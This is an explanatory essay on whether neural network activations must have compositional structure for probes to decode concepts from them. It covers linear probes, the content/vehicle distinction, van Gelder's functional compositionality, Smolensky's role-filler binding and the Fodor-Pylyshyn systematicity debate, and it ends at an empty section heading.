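# Whether neural network representations must be compositional for concepts to be decoded

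## Contents, vehicles and probes

An artificial neural network computes its output from its input in many small arithmetic steps, which produce long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by examining these numbers. One of its basic techniques is decoding, which means working out which concepts the activations for a given input carry, for instance that a sentence is about cats or that its tone is hostile. Concepts often combine, as in the thought that cats chase dogs, which involves cats, dogs and chasing in a particular arrangement. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have long disagreed about whether the activity behind such a thought must have parts in a matching arrangement, and the disagreement bears on what it takes to decode the concepts.

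### Activations and probes

A list of d numbers is a vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with d dimensions, the activation space. In current networks d commonly runs from several hundred to several thousand. The network works in layers, each of which takes in the vectors of the layer before and passes on new ones. Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token's position. That vector starts as an embedding, a stock list of numbers for the token, and every layer then adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the vector after layer ℓ as

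h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at its own position. At any layer, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have added. The terms of this sum are the outputs of components, and the equation has no separate terms for cats and chasing.

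Since the vector at a given layer is only a list of numbers, a researcher can train a second, much smaller model on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the idea as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. Suppose the property is whether a sentence mentions a cat. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the network, half of them with a cat, saves the vector h from one layer for each, and labels it yes or no. A linear probe then has one weight for each coordinate of h and a constant b, and computes the score

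w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

A positive score counts as a yes. Training adjusts w and b to make the scores fit the labels as closely as possible, while the network stays frozen. With only two coordinates, w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the vector (3, 1) scores 4, which is a yes, and the vector (0, 2) scores −3, which is a no. Researchers usually measure success by accuracy on sentences held back from training, which in this case has to beat the 50% that guessing would achieve. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version to compare the layers of a network, and found that the classes grew steadily easier to separate with a linear probe at deeper layers. Other probes use a small neural network instead of the weighted sum.

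Probe accuracy depends a good deal on how the researcher frames the concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62–75% accurate. Nanda's team then kept the network the same but relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, and accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%.

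The weights w of a successful probe also give a direction in activation space, called a concept direction. Moving h along w raises the probe's score, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. Another common way to find a concept direction is to subtract the average vector over inputs without the concept from the average over inputs with it. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations partway through the network's computation is called an intervention, and it tests whether the direction affects the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where subtracting the average vector for prompts a model complies with from the average for prompts it refuses gives a direction, and edits along that direction can strongly raise or lower the model's tendency to refuse. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a concept is linearly readable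 at some layer from the claim that later layers use it, and high probe accuracy supports only the first.

### What carries and what it carries

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, which is what the representation is about. On a map of a coastline, the vehicle is the ink on the paper and the content is the coast and sea that the ink depicts. The vehicle need not share the properties of what it represents, so dry ink can depict a wet sea. The blog post *First mention of ‘content/vehicle’ distinction?* tentatively traces the terminology to an essay that Daniel Dennett published in 1978.

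Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, applies the distinction between contents and vehicles to neural networks. The contents of an image classifier's representations are things like dog heads, curves or fur. The vehicles are whatever carries those contents inside the network, which could be the activation of a single unit, or a region or direction in activation space. Contents can also be relations, or propositions such as "Paris is the capital of France".

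Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, concludes that we should not assume that a property of the vehicle is also a property of the content, or the reverse. The two may well share properties, as when towns that are close together in the country are also close together on an ordinary map. But we learn this by looking at how maps work. It does not follow from the fact that the map is about the country.

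Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents, and Williams's post is mainly about that word. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which makes a feature something inside the network. The same paper describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features belong to the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also call features directions in activation space. Recent work has not settled on one use. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Lee and colleagues, writing in the same year, use "feature" for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate.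 The internal uses also vary, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits.

A commenter under Williams's post thought the ambiguity fairly harmless, since on either reading a feature is one part of a whole that divides into parts that can combine. That is probably right for many purposes, but the ambiguity is less harmless when the question is whether the parts of the input match the parts of the activation vector. If "the cat feature" names both the cat in the sentence and some piece of the activation vector, a researcher who has found the first in the input will seem to have found the second in the network, even though that is a separate empirical claim.

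Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, return to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's problem of what makes a vehicle carry one content rather than another. Suppose that dogs normally trigger a certain internal state, and that a horse in bad light sometimes triggers it too. Correlation alone cannot decide whether the state is about dogs, in which case the horse triggers it by mistake, or about dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, in which case there is no mistake. One influential family of answers appeals to function, meaning what the state helps the system do. A highly accurate probe for "cat" therefore shows that some activations correlate with the researcher's label, but the stronger claim that their content is *cat* needs some support from the role those activations play.

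### Compositional content

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, but their arrangement determines which animal does the chasing, so either sentence could be true while the other is false. A content is compositional when simpler contents and the way they combine determine what it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise", and adds that only some stretches of a sentence are its proper parts, or constituents. On the usual analysis, "chase dogs" is a constituent of "cats chase dogs", but "cats chase" is not.

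The notion of compositionality comes from the study of language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, a system of symbols is compositional if the meaning of every complex expression depends only on its syntactic structure and the meanings of its simple parts. This definition relates expressions to meanings, and leaves open the disputed question of whether meanings themselves literally have parts. Keller (2022), in *Does Compositionality Entail Complexity?*, calls the view that propositions do have parts the reigning one in philosophy of language, and in his title he questions one argument for it. Here, "the parts of a content" can mean just the simpler contents that determine the complex one, which is neutral on that dispute.

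Vehicles can also be compositional, if simpler vehicles and a general rule for combining them determine the complex vehicle. In the printed sentence "cats chase dogs", for example, the word "cats" is a piece of ink whose shape recurs in "cats sleep", and English grammar governs how the words combine. Road signs are somewhat similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the no-left-turn sign, whose shape, colours and arrow each appear on other signs and contribute much the same meaning there.

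### The question about decoding

Decoding a concept may assume that the vehicle has parts matching the parts of the content, in which case a decoder would fail on a network without them. Alternatively, successful decoding may show that the vehicle has such parts, which would make a working decoder evidence about how the network organises its activations. Philosophers disagreed about a more general form of this question well before anyone probed a language model. Hurley describes classicists, who hold that structured thought requires internal vehicles with a structure like that of sentences, and connectionists, who allow that neural networks might support such thought without it. The question remains unsettled for present-day networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists among the open questions how the simple vehicles for objects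 and properties combine into vehicles for whole facts.

It is easy to see why people infer matching parts from successful probes. Suppose that the vector for "cats chase dogs" really were a sum,

h = e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs),

with one vector per concept, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. A probe with w = e(cats) and b = 0 would then score exactly 1 whenever a sentence mentioned cats and 0 when it did not, and the same recipe would work for every other concept. (A plain sum comes out the same for "dogs chase cats", so this picture needs some addition to keep track of who chases whom.) *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) places linear probes among a family of methods that this additive picture unifies. The picture explains why probes succeed, and it is natural to take their success as a sign that the picture is true.

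That step infers one possible cause from an effect. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, identify a similar implicit inference in much probing work, namely that if a linear probe can recover a factor, the model must have learned that factor as an axis of its representation. They object that a linear probe can also recover factors from networks with random weights, if those networks have enough dimensions. The form of probing results probably makes the inference more tempting. A researcher who trains probes for cats, dogs and chasing gets a separate weight vector for each concept, but these vectors are parts of the decoder.

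Outside neural networks there are plain cases in which the inference fails. Take a numbered list:

1. Cats chase dogs.
2. Dogs chase cats.
3. Cats chase birds.

Two people who both have the list can send each other messages by number. The numeral 2 then carries the content that dogs chase cats, and the receiver can recover all of it, including which animal does the chasing, even though no part of the numeral stands for dogs or for chasing. Longer numerals have digits as parts, but the meaning of the whole need not depend on what the digits mean separately. Telegraph operators in the nineteenth century saved time with a code of this sort. 2 meant "very important", 5 was used to ask whether the other station had any business to send, and 25 meant "busy on another wire", which an operator could not have worked out from the meanings of 2 and 5.

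The list shows that it is logically possible for a reader to recover a structured content from a vehicle without matching structure. Whether networks resemble the list depends on what "compositional" and "decoded" mean. A vector that is a sum of concept vectors is compositional in one sense, but there are looser and stricter senses. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) treats the additive case as a special instance of a broader criterion, on which a representation is compositional if one can recode it as strings of discrete symbols that a simple rule interprets. Researchers can also measure additive structure separately from decodability. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports both the accuracy of linear probes and how much of the variation in the vectors a sum of concept vectors reproduces.

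The numbered list illustrates several senses of "decoded". If we treat the line number n as an activation vector with one coordinate, the linear readout 2.5 − n is positive for lines 1 and 2 and negative for line 3, so it perfectly detects whether a line mentions dogs. No linear readout can detect whether dogs do the chasing, which is true only of line 2, because wn + b changes sign at most once as n increases. A lookup table can do both tasks. If we add a fourth line, "Birds chase dogs", the readout gives −1.5, which wrongly indicates that the line doesn't mention dogs. The old table has no entry for the new line, even though every word in it was already on the list.

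## Ways in which a vehicle can be compositional

The lookup table for the numbered list had no entry for "Birds chase dogs", but anyone who reads English understands the printed sentence the first time they see it, because they know the words and the word order. Some vehicles fall between a bare line number and a printed sentence. Nobody could point to a word in them, but a general procedure can still recover every word and its place. Several codes that researchers have proposed for neural networks are of this kind. Other proposed codes allow the words to be recovered, but not who chases whom.

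### Parts that are present in the whole

Much of the vocabulary for these differences comes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), which relies on the distinction between types and tokens. If the word "cats" appears twice on a page, that is one type and two tokens. A compositional scheme has a set of primitive types (such as words), a set of expression types (such as sentences), and constituency relations that determine which types are constituents of which. These don't determine what a token looks like, so a scheme also needs a mode of combination, which is a way of making sentence tokens out of word tokens.

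A mode of combination is concatenative if every token of an expression literally contains a token of each of its constituents. Printed English and the notation of logic both work this way. Any inscription of (P&Q), for example, contains a P, an & and a Q. The constituents don't have to stand end to end, as long as some part or feature of the whole counts as a token of each one.

A neural network can also hold its input this way. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was a letter and the three letters on either side. Each of the seven positions had its own pool of input units, with one unit for each possible letter, so one could identify the third letter from the third pool alone. Smolensky compares these pools to registers, the fixed storage slots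 of a computer, and says that most networks that handled structured data at the time used such pools.

In a toy example, a sentence's vector has four coordinates, the first two for the subject and the last two for the object, and the verb is left out. If the vector for cats is (1, 2) and the vector for dogs is (3, 1), "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2).

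Defenders of symbolic models of the mind had concatenation in mind. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whose 1988 attack on neural network models prompted van Gelder's paper, wrote that in a classical machine the tokens of "A&B" "literally contain, as proper parts" tokens of "A". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had earlier defined a physical symbol system as one that contains, at any instant, symbols that stand in some physical relation to one another. Van Gelder emphasizes the words "at any instant". A symbol that the machine could obtain only by further processing would not exist until later, so it would not satisfy the definition.

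### Parts that a procedure can recover

Van Gelder then replaces containment with the weaker condition that there be general, effective and reliable processes for building a token of the whole from its constituents and for taking it apart into them. He calls a scheme that meets this condition functionally compositional, and "merely" functionally compositional if the wholes do not in general contain their parts.

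His main example is a way of turning formulas into numbers that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a common method, and the one Gödel himself used, relies on products of powers of prime numbers. Give each symbol a positive whole number. Raise the first prime, 2, to the number of the first symbol, raise 3 to the number of the second symbol and 5 to the number of the third, and multiply the results. With chase = 1, dogs = 2 and cats = 3, the two sentences become

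cats chase dogs: 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 8 × 3 × 25 = 600

dogs chase cats: 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 4 × 3 × 125 = 1500.

To decode 600, we count how many times it can be divided by each prime in turn. It can be divided by 2 three times (300, 150, 75), so the first word is number 3, cats. The remaining 75 can be divided by 3 once, which gives 25, so the second word is number 1, chase. Then 25 can be divided by 5 twice, so the third word is number 2, dogs. This always recovers the original words, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order of the factors.

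The numeral 600 contains no 1, 2 or 3. Van Gelder's own example assigns 3 to the negation sign and 5 to the letter P, so "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. He points out that every written 5 has a flat top, and no digit in 1944 does. The numeral 1500 contains a 1, which is the number for "chase", but only by coincidence. That 1 stands for one thousand, and it disappears if we write the number in base twelve (A50, with A for ten). The digits of a numeral are determined by the rules of decimal notation, which are unrelated to the grammar of the sentences.

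The Gödel code and the numbered list both use a plain number to stand for a sentence, but the rule for the Gödel code is general. If birds get the number 4, "Birds chase dogs" becomes 2⁴ × 3¹ × 5² = 1200, and the same factoring procedure decodes it correctly although nobody has used that number before. Functional compositionality has to require a general rule because, for any finite set of sentences, a code that gives different sentences different vehicles has a decoding table. Without that requirement, the numbered list would also count as functionally compositional.

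Van Gelder sums up his view of neural networks as "representations of structure need not be structured representations". One of his examples is the recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), which Jordan Pollack describes in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*. A RAAM has two halves that are trained together. The compressor turns two patterns of k numbers each into one pattern of k numbers, and the reconstructor turns that pattern back into the original two. To encode the tree (dogs (chase cats)), the compressor first combines the patterns for chase and cats, then combines the result with the pattern for dogs. To decode it, the reconstructor splits the final pattern into the pattern for dogs and a remainder, then splits the remainder into the patterns for chase and cats.

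The pattern for the whole sentence is the same length as the pattern for a single word, so it has no room for the words side by side. Van Gelder reports that careful analysis of such patterns finds nothing in them that could count as a token of a word. But they do have another kind of structure. In one experiment, Pollack trained a RAAM with ten hidden units on trees of grammatical categories, such as a determiner followed by a noun. Trees of the same phrase type received similar patterns, and the third unit seemed to separate whole sentences from everything else, although phrase types were not built into the network. The network could represent only 32 trees beyond those it had trained on, so it only partly met the demand for a general procedure.

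### Sums of concept vectors

The additive code is the plain sum of concept vectors that would explain why probes succeed. Take cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1) as before, and let chase = (0, 2). Then

cats chase dogs: (1, 2) + (0, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 5)

dogs chase cats: (3, 1) + (0, 2) + (1, 2) = (4, 5).

Changing the numbers or adding dimensions would not help, because the order of terms doesn't affect their sum. A more powerful decoder would not help either, because it would receive the same input for both sentences and so have to give the same output.

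Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, regard a weighted sum of concept vectors as a good way to represent an unordered set. If the vectors are at least nearly at right angles and few concepts are present at once, a probe that uses one concept's vector as its weights returns roughly that concept's weight in the sum. This works even with more concepts than dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. The additive code can therefore be functionally compositional for sets of concepts, but not for sentences. In their example, a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck have the same sum, so nothing can recover the subject and object from it.

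The order problem also arises when the parts are kept separate. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, considers networks that have a single unit for each concept. Such a network switches on the same three units, for the girl, loving and John, to represent both "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl". So a vehicle can have a separate part for each concept in a content without recording how the concepts fit together.

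One fix is to give each combination of word and position its own vector, so that "cats chase dogs" becomes e(cats-as-subject) + e(chase-as-verb) + e(dogs-as-object). This encoding distinguishes the sentence from "dogs chase cats". But 10,000 nouns would need 20,000 unrelated vectors to cover subjects and objects, and knowing the vector for cats as subject wouldn't help predict the vector for cats as object. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* describes this option as unlikely for large language models, partly because of the vocabulary it would require.

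### Roles and fillers

Smolensky's role-filler code gets the same effect with fewer stored vectors. It has one vector for each filler, such as cats, and one for each role, such as subject, and a general operation that combines them into a vector for the pair. With 10,000 nouns and two roles, it needs to store 10,002 vectors.

The operation is the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. It produces a matrix whose first column is the filler f times the first coordinate of the role r, whose second column is f times the second coordinate, and so on. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these matrices over all the filler-role pairs.

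Take cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1) again, leave out the verb, and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). For "cats chase dogs" the steps are:

- cats ⊗ subject has the columns (1, 2) and (0, 0);
- dogs ⊗ object has the columns (3, 1) and (3, 1);
- their sum, the binding matrix, has the columns (4, 3) and (3, 1).

For "dogs chase cats", the same steps give the columns (4, 3) and (1, 2). The two sentences have the same first column because both roles have 1 as their first coordinate, which makes that column the additive code for the two nouns. The second columns differ, and they encode which noun is the subject. If every role had the same vector, the two sentences would again have the same code.

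Smolensky calls the reverse operation unbinding. Multiplying a matrix with columns c₁ and c₂ by a vector (a, b) gives a·c₁ + b·c₂. Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by (1, −1) therefore gives (4, 3) − (3, 1) = (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

The vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) come from the roles alone. Multiplying the binding matrix by any vector u gives the sum of the fillers, each weighted by r·u, where r is that filler's role and r·u is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. To recover the subject, we need a u with subject·u = 1 and object·u = 0. The vector (1, −1) works, since (1, 0)·(1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. Because u depends only on the roles, it works for any pair of nouns, including new pairs. Smolensky proves that if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted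 sum of the others, then every role has such a vector and unbinding is exact. At most two two-dimensional vectors can be linearly independent, so adding the verb to this example would take a third dimension.

A simpler but less effective procedure multiplies the matrix by the role vector itself. Multiplying by the subject role (1, 0) returns (4, 3), which is the sum of the vectors for cats and dogs. Multiplying by the object role (1, 1) returns (7, 4), which is the cats vector plus twice the dogs vector. Smolensky calls the unwanted part of each result "intrusion", and it disappears only if the role vectors are at right angles.

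But if some intrusion is acceptable, a network can use more roles than it has dimensions for them. For random role vectors of length 1 in N dimensions, Smolensky calculates that each of the other roles intrudes with an average strength of about √(2/(π(N − 1))). With N = 101 that is about 0.08, so with about 13 pairs the intrusions would add up to the size of the right answer. He considers this estimate very conservative because it adds the sizes of errors that partly cancel in practice.

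Activation vectors in a trained network do not come as matrices, and their length need not match the number of products. The version of the code in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* therefore adds a last step,

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where W is a matrix that turns the grid of products into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant vector. W can stretch and rotate the space so thoroughly that the numbers in h look meaningless to a human reader. As long as it keeps different binding matrices different, however, a decoder can subtract b, reverse W and unbind. Each coordinate of the recovered filler is then a linear readout of h. The same paper fits codes of this form to trained models and reports a close match.

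Wattenberg and Viégas describe a closely related scheme, in which two fixed matrices A and B turn an ordered pair of vectors x and y into Ax + By. The role-filler code has the same form, because after W is applied, each role amounts to a matrix that transforms its filler. The concept "cats" therefore contributes one direction to h as subject and another as object, so a concept may not have a single direction of its own.

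The role-filler code includes some of the simpler codes as special cases. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), which places cats and dogs side by side as in the toy register. Concatenation is therefore a role-filler code with particular role vectors. The Gödel code is closely related. The natural logarithm of 600 is 3 ln 2 + 1 ln 3 + 2 ln 5, or about 2.08 + 1.10 + 3.22 = 6.40, which is a sum of word numbers multiplied by position factors. But these factors are three roles in a one-dimensional space, so they are not linearly independent and linear unbinding is impossible. Factoring 600 recovers the words only because the word numbers are whole numbers.

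### The objection that the parts cannot cause anything

In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that constituents of Smolensky's kind have no causal role. As Chalmers reports their argument, a process can be sensitive to the structure of a representation only if the representation contains explicit tokens of its meaningful parts. Under his definition of such parts, A is a classical constituent of B if the content of A is a constituent of the content of B and A itself occurs as a syntactic part of B.

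In the example, the next layer of the network receives the columns (4, 3) and (3, 1), and it responds only to those four numbers. Neither column is the vector for cats, (1, 2). The second column is the vector for dogs, but only because the subject role happens to have a zero there. If the subject role were (2, 1), the columns would be (5, 5) and (4, 3), and neither would match a noun. We can write the matrix as a sum of two pairs, but also as infinitely many other sums. On this view, the parts exist only in our description of the matrix, so they can't cause anything. To use the structure, a network would first have to recover the nouns as explicit vectors, and it would then be a classical machine built out of neural parts.

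Van Gelder thinks defenders of the classical view would concede too much if they tried to avoid the dispute by saying that the theory only concerns thought at an abstract level, so that merely functional constituents in the hardware would be enough. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that the structure of classical representations maps directly onto structures in the brain, because their explanation of thinking depends on what the symbol tokens cause. A defender who gives up the tokens therefore needs another explanation of how the machinery works.

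One reply to Fodor and McLaughlin is that unbinding is itself a process that responds to the structure. Chalmers accepts this but does not find it very interesting, because a network that always unpacked its representations before operating on them would be implementing a classical machine. He is more interested in networks that transform a compressed representation directly.

Pollack used a RAAM that had learned 16-number patterns for trees of the form (LOVED X Y), where X and Y could each be any of four people. He then trained a second network, with eight hidden units, to turn the pattern for (LOVED X Y) into the pattern for (LOVED Y X). The second network had no built-in step for finding X and Y or moving them. It trained on 12 of the 16 possible combinations and got the other four right.

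Chalmers ran a larger test in 1990. He used active sentences like "John loves Michael" and passive ones like "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words each for the subject, verb and object, there were 125 sentences of each type. A RAAM learned to compress all 250 sentences into patterns of 13 numbers and decode them again. A separate network, also with 13 hidden units, then trained on 75 of the pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive counterpart. Chalmers gave it the patterns for the other 50 active sentences and decoded its outputs with the RAAM. All 50 were correct. The reverse transformation also succeeded every time. He notes that a network that had only memorised its training pairs would have done no better than chance on new ones.

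The test sentences were new only to the transformation network, since the RAAM had trained on all of them. A random 75 of the 125 sentences will almost certainly include every word in every slot it can fill, so the test sentences were new combinations of words the network had already seen in those slots. When Chalmers trained the RAAM itself on only a sample of the sentences, it generalised poorly. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to his choice of codes for individual words rather than to the architecture, and reports perfect generalisation on his sentences with different codes.

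A classicist could also suspect that the 13 hidden units had learned to separate the names, which would reintroduce explicit constituents partway through the computation. The design does not require this step, but does not rule it out.

The role-filler code allows a cleaner test, because one can follow every number. With the subject role (2, 1) and the object role (1, 1), the matrix for any sentence has the columns

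2 × subject noun + object noun, and subject noun + object noun.

A process can exchange subject and object by keeping the second column and replacing the first with three times the second minus the first. For "cats chase dogs", the first column changes from (5, 5) to 3 × (4, 3) − (5, 5) = (7, 4). The new columns, (7, 4) and (4, 3), are the code for "dogs chase cats". The rule works for every pair of nouns, and in this example neither of the noun vectors, (1, 2) and (3, 1), occurs at any stage. So a process does not always have to produce explicit tokens of the parts before it can respect the structure.

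Fodor and McLaughlin could accept the arithmetic and still deny that the cats vector caused anything, since only the four numbers in the matrix had any effect. That may be right if a cause has to be a separate physical piece. But changing the filler changes those numbers. If birds = (2, 2) replaces cats as the subject, the columns change from (5, 5) and (4, 3) to (7, 5) and (5, 3), by an amount that depends only on the two fillers and the subject role. Any later process that uses those numbers can be affected by the change. An intervention on the activations can make the same change without altering the input sentence.

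An observation of Smolensky's raises a further difficulty for the objection. Suppose one network keeps its fillers in separate slots, another blends them, and a linear change of coordinates turns the first code into the second. If each unit simply computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the two networks can behave in exactly the same way, with a few qualifications. It would be odd if the representation of cats had effects in one and none in the other. The equivalence breaks down once the units are nonlinear, as they are in any modern network. Damage to a few units can also have different effects in the two networks, and the usual learning methods may find different solutions. So whether the parts occupy separate places can matter a great deal to how a network learns and fails, but not to whether it can use the parts at all.

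The networks did not end the dispute. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether models like Pollack's and Chalmers's met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, was still replying to Smolensky's defence of his code. By then the disagreement was no longer only about tokens. In a passage Chalmers quotes, Fodor and McLaughlin write that an explanation must show why minds always treat related thoughts alike, not just that a network can.

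## The argument that structured thoughts need structured vehicles

The demand that a theory explain why minds treat related thoughts alike goes back to the 1988 attack on neural network models. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, point out that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this property of thought systematicity. If aRb is the thought that a stands in the relation R to b, their argument runs as follows:

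1. Anyone who can think aRb can also think bRa.
2. This is no accident, but a consequence of how minds work.
3. The only explanation is that the vehicles of the two thoughts are made of the same parts, differently arranged.
4. Therefore the vehicles of thoughts have constituent structure.

The conclusion is the core of the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that mental representations have "a syntactically and semantically regimented constituent structure" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*). Fodor and Pylyshyn also conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where its states have contents, though they allow that a network might implement the symbols.

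Fodor and Pylyshyn introduce the argument with language. Someone could memorise a phrase book and learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position because they know the grammar. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and any noun phrase, transitive verb and noun phrase in that order make a sentence, then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences. A speaker who knows these facts can form all four. Like most psychologists, they assume that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. If so, thought must be at least as systematic as language, and Fodor and Pylyshyn offer the same kind of explanation for it.

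Fodor and Pylyshyn say in a footnote that the complexity of a vehicle does not follow from the complexity of its content. Both sides can agree that the thought that P and Q includes the thought that P, and still disagree about whether anything inside the thinker has matching parts. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim about explanation, rather than on the premise that the thought itself has parts.

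### Are the premises true?

Fodor and Pylyshyn don't think systematicity depends on having a language. If it did, many animals could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question, but are "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare. They also accept some exceptions, since an animal may react to the shape of a predator as an unanalysed whole, in which case the vehicle of its representation may well be simple.

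The first premise is less secure for thoughts that make little sense when reversed. It is easy to think that the girl drinks the milk, but people could reasonably disagree about whether anyone really thinks that the milk drinks the girl. This does little to weaken the argument, which needs only many pairs like John and the girl.

The second premise is more demanding than it looks. One can build a network that represents both aRb and bRa, or one that represents only aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that connectionism permits both kinds of network, so it doesn't explain why every mind should be able to represent both relations.

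However, constituent structure permits gaps too. In a language where "John" belongs to a class of phrases that can only be subjects and "the girl" to a class that can only be objects, sentences have parts, but "the girl loves John" is not a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently in the two positions, but having parts does not guarantee this. The classical explanation must also assume that the same parts can fill either position. That assumption is natural, but a connectionist can make a similar one about a network's code.

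Whether the third premise is true depends on the code. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a proposal on which the thought that John loves the girl is a set of three features, one of which is John-as-agent. This is the code from the previous section that gives every combination of word and position its own vector. They object that, on this proposal, John-as-agent is no more closely related to John-as-patient than to "has a handle", so the fact that someone can think that John loves the girl gives no reason to expect that they can also think that the girl loves John. The objection seems right for that code, but it does not apply to Smolensky's role-filler code, which uses the same vector for John in both thoughts.

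*Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) replies that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assume that connectionists do without structured representations. Fodor and McLaughlin tried to close this gap in the argument by objecting that the parts in Smolensky's code have no causal role. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) still presents the challenge as a dilemma: either connectionism cannot explain systematicity and is inadequate, or it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought and so is not an alternative to one.

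The force of the dilemma depends on what counts as implementing a language of thought. If any vehicle that a general rule builds from simpler vehicles counts, then the role-filler code implements one, and the hypothesis is much weaker than its defenders intended. If the vehicle must literally contain its parts, systematicity gives no reason to accept that requirement. A device that can apply the rule for combining fillers and roles to John and the girl in one order can apply it in the other, whether or not the result contains a separate piece for John. So the argument gives some support to functional compositionality, but it does not favour concatenation over the alternatives. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the networks connectionists offered as counterexamples do not refute their conclusion.

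Large language models have changed the evidence for the third premise. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks now show the behaviour that researchers once took as a sign of symbols in the human mind. One of its examples is a language model writing a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in its training. It also cites a study of GPT-2, a much older model, in which about 67% of the sentences the model generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

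Nobody gave these networks symbols or rules for combining them. Griffiths and colleagues infer that behaviour of this kind is no longer good evidence that a mind uses symbolic vehicles. In their view, symbolic systems such as grammar and logic still describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve, but the processes that solve it may not be symbolic. They observe that the networks acquired these abilities by training on language, computer code and mathematics, which are products of symbolic systems. Their view resembles the distinction between content and vehicle, since we can have a good description of what a system computes without knowing what its internal states look like.

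Griffiths and colleagues do not rule out structured vehicles in language models. A network could have developed its own version of symbols during training, in which case Fodor and Pylyshyn would have been wrong about what networks can learn but right about what systematic thought requires. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between a network with its own symbols and one with none. The models' behaviour is consistent with either possibility, so researchers have to look at the activations to distinguish them.

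### The generality constraint

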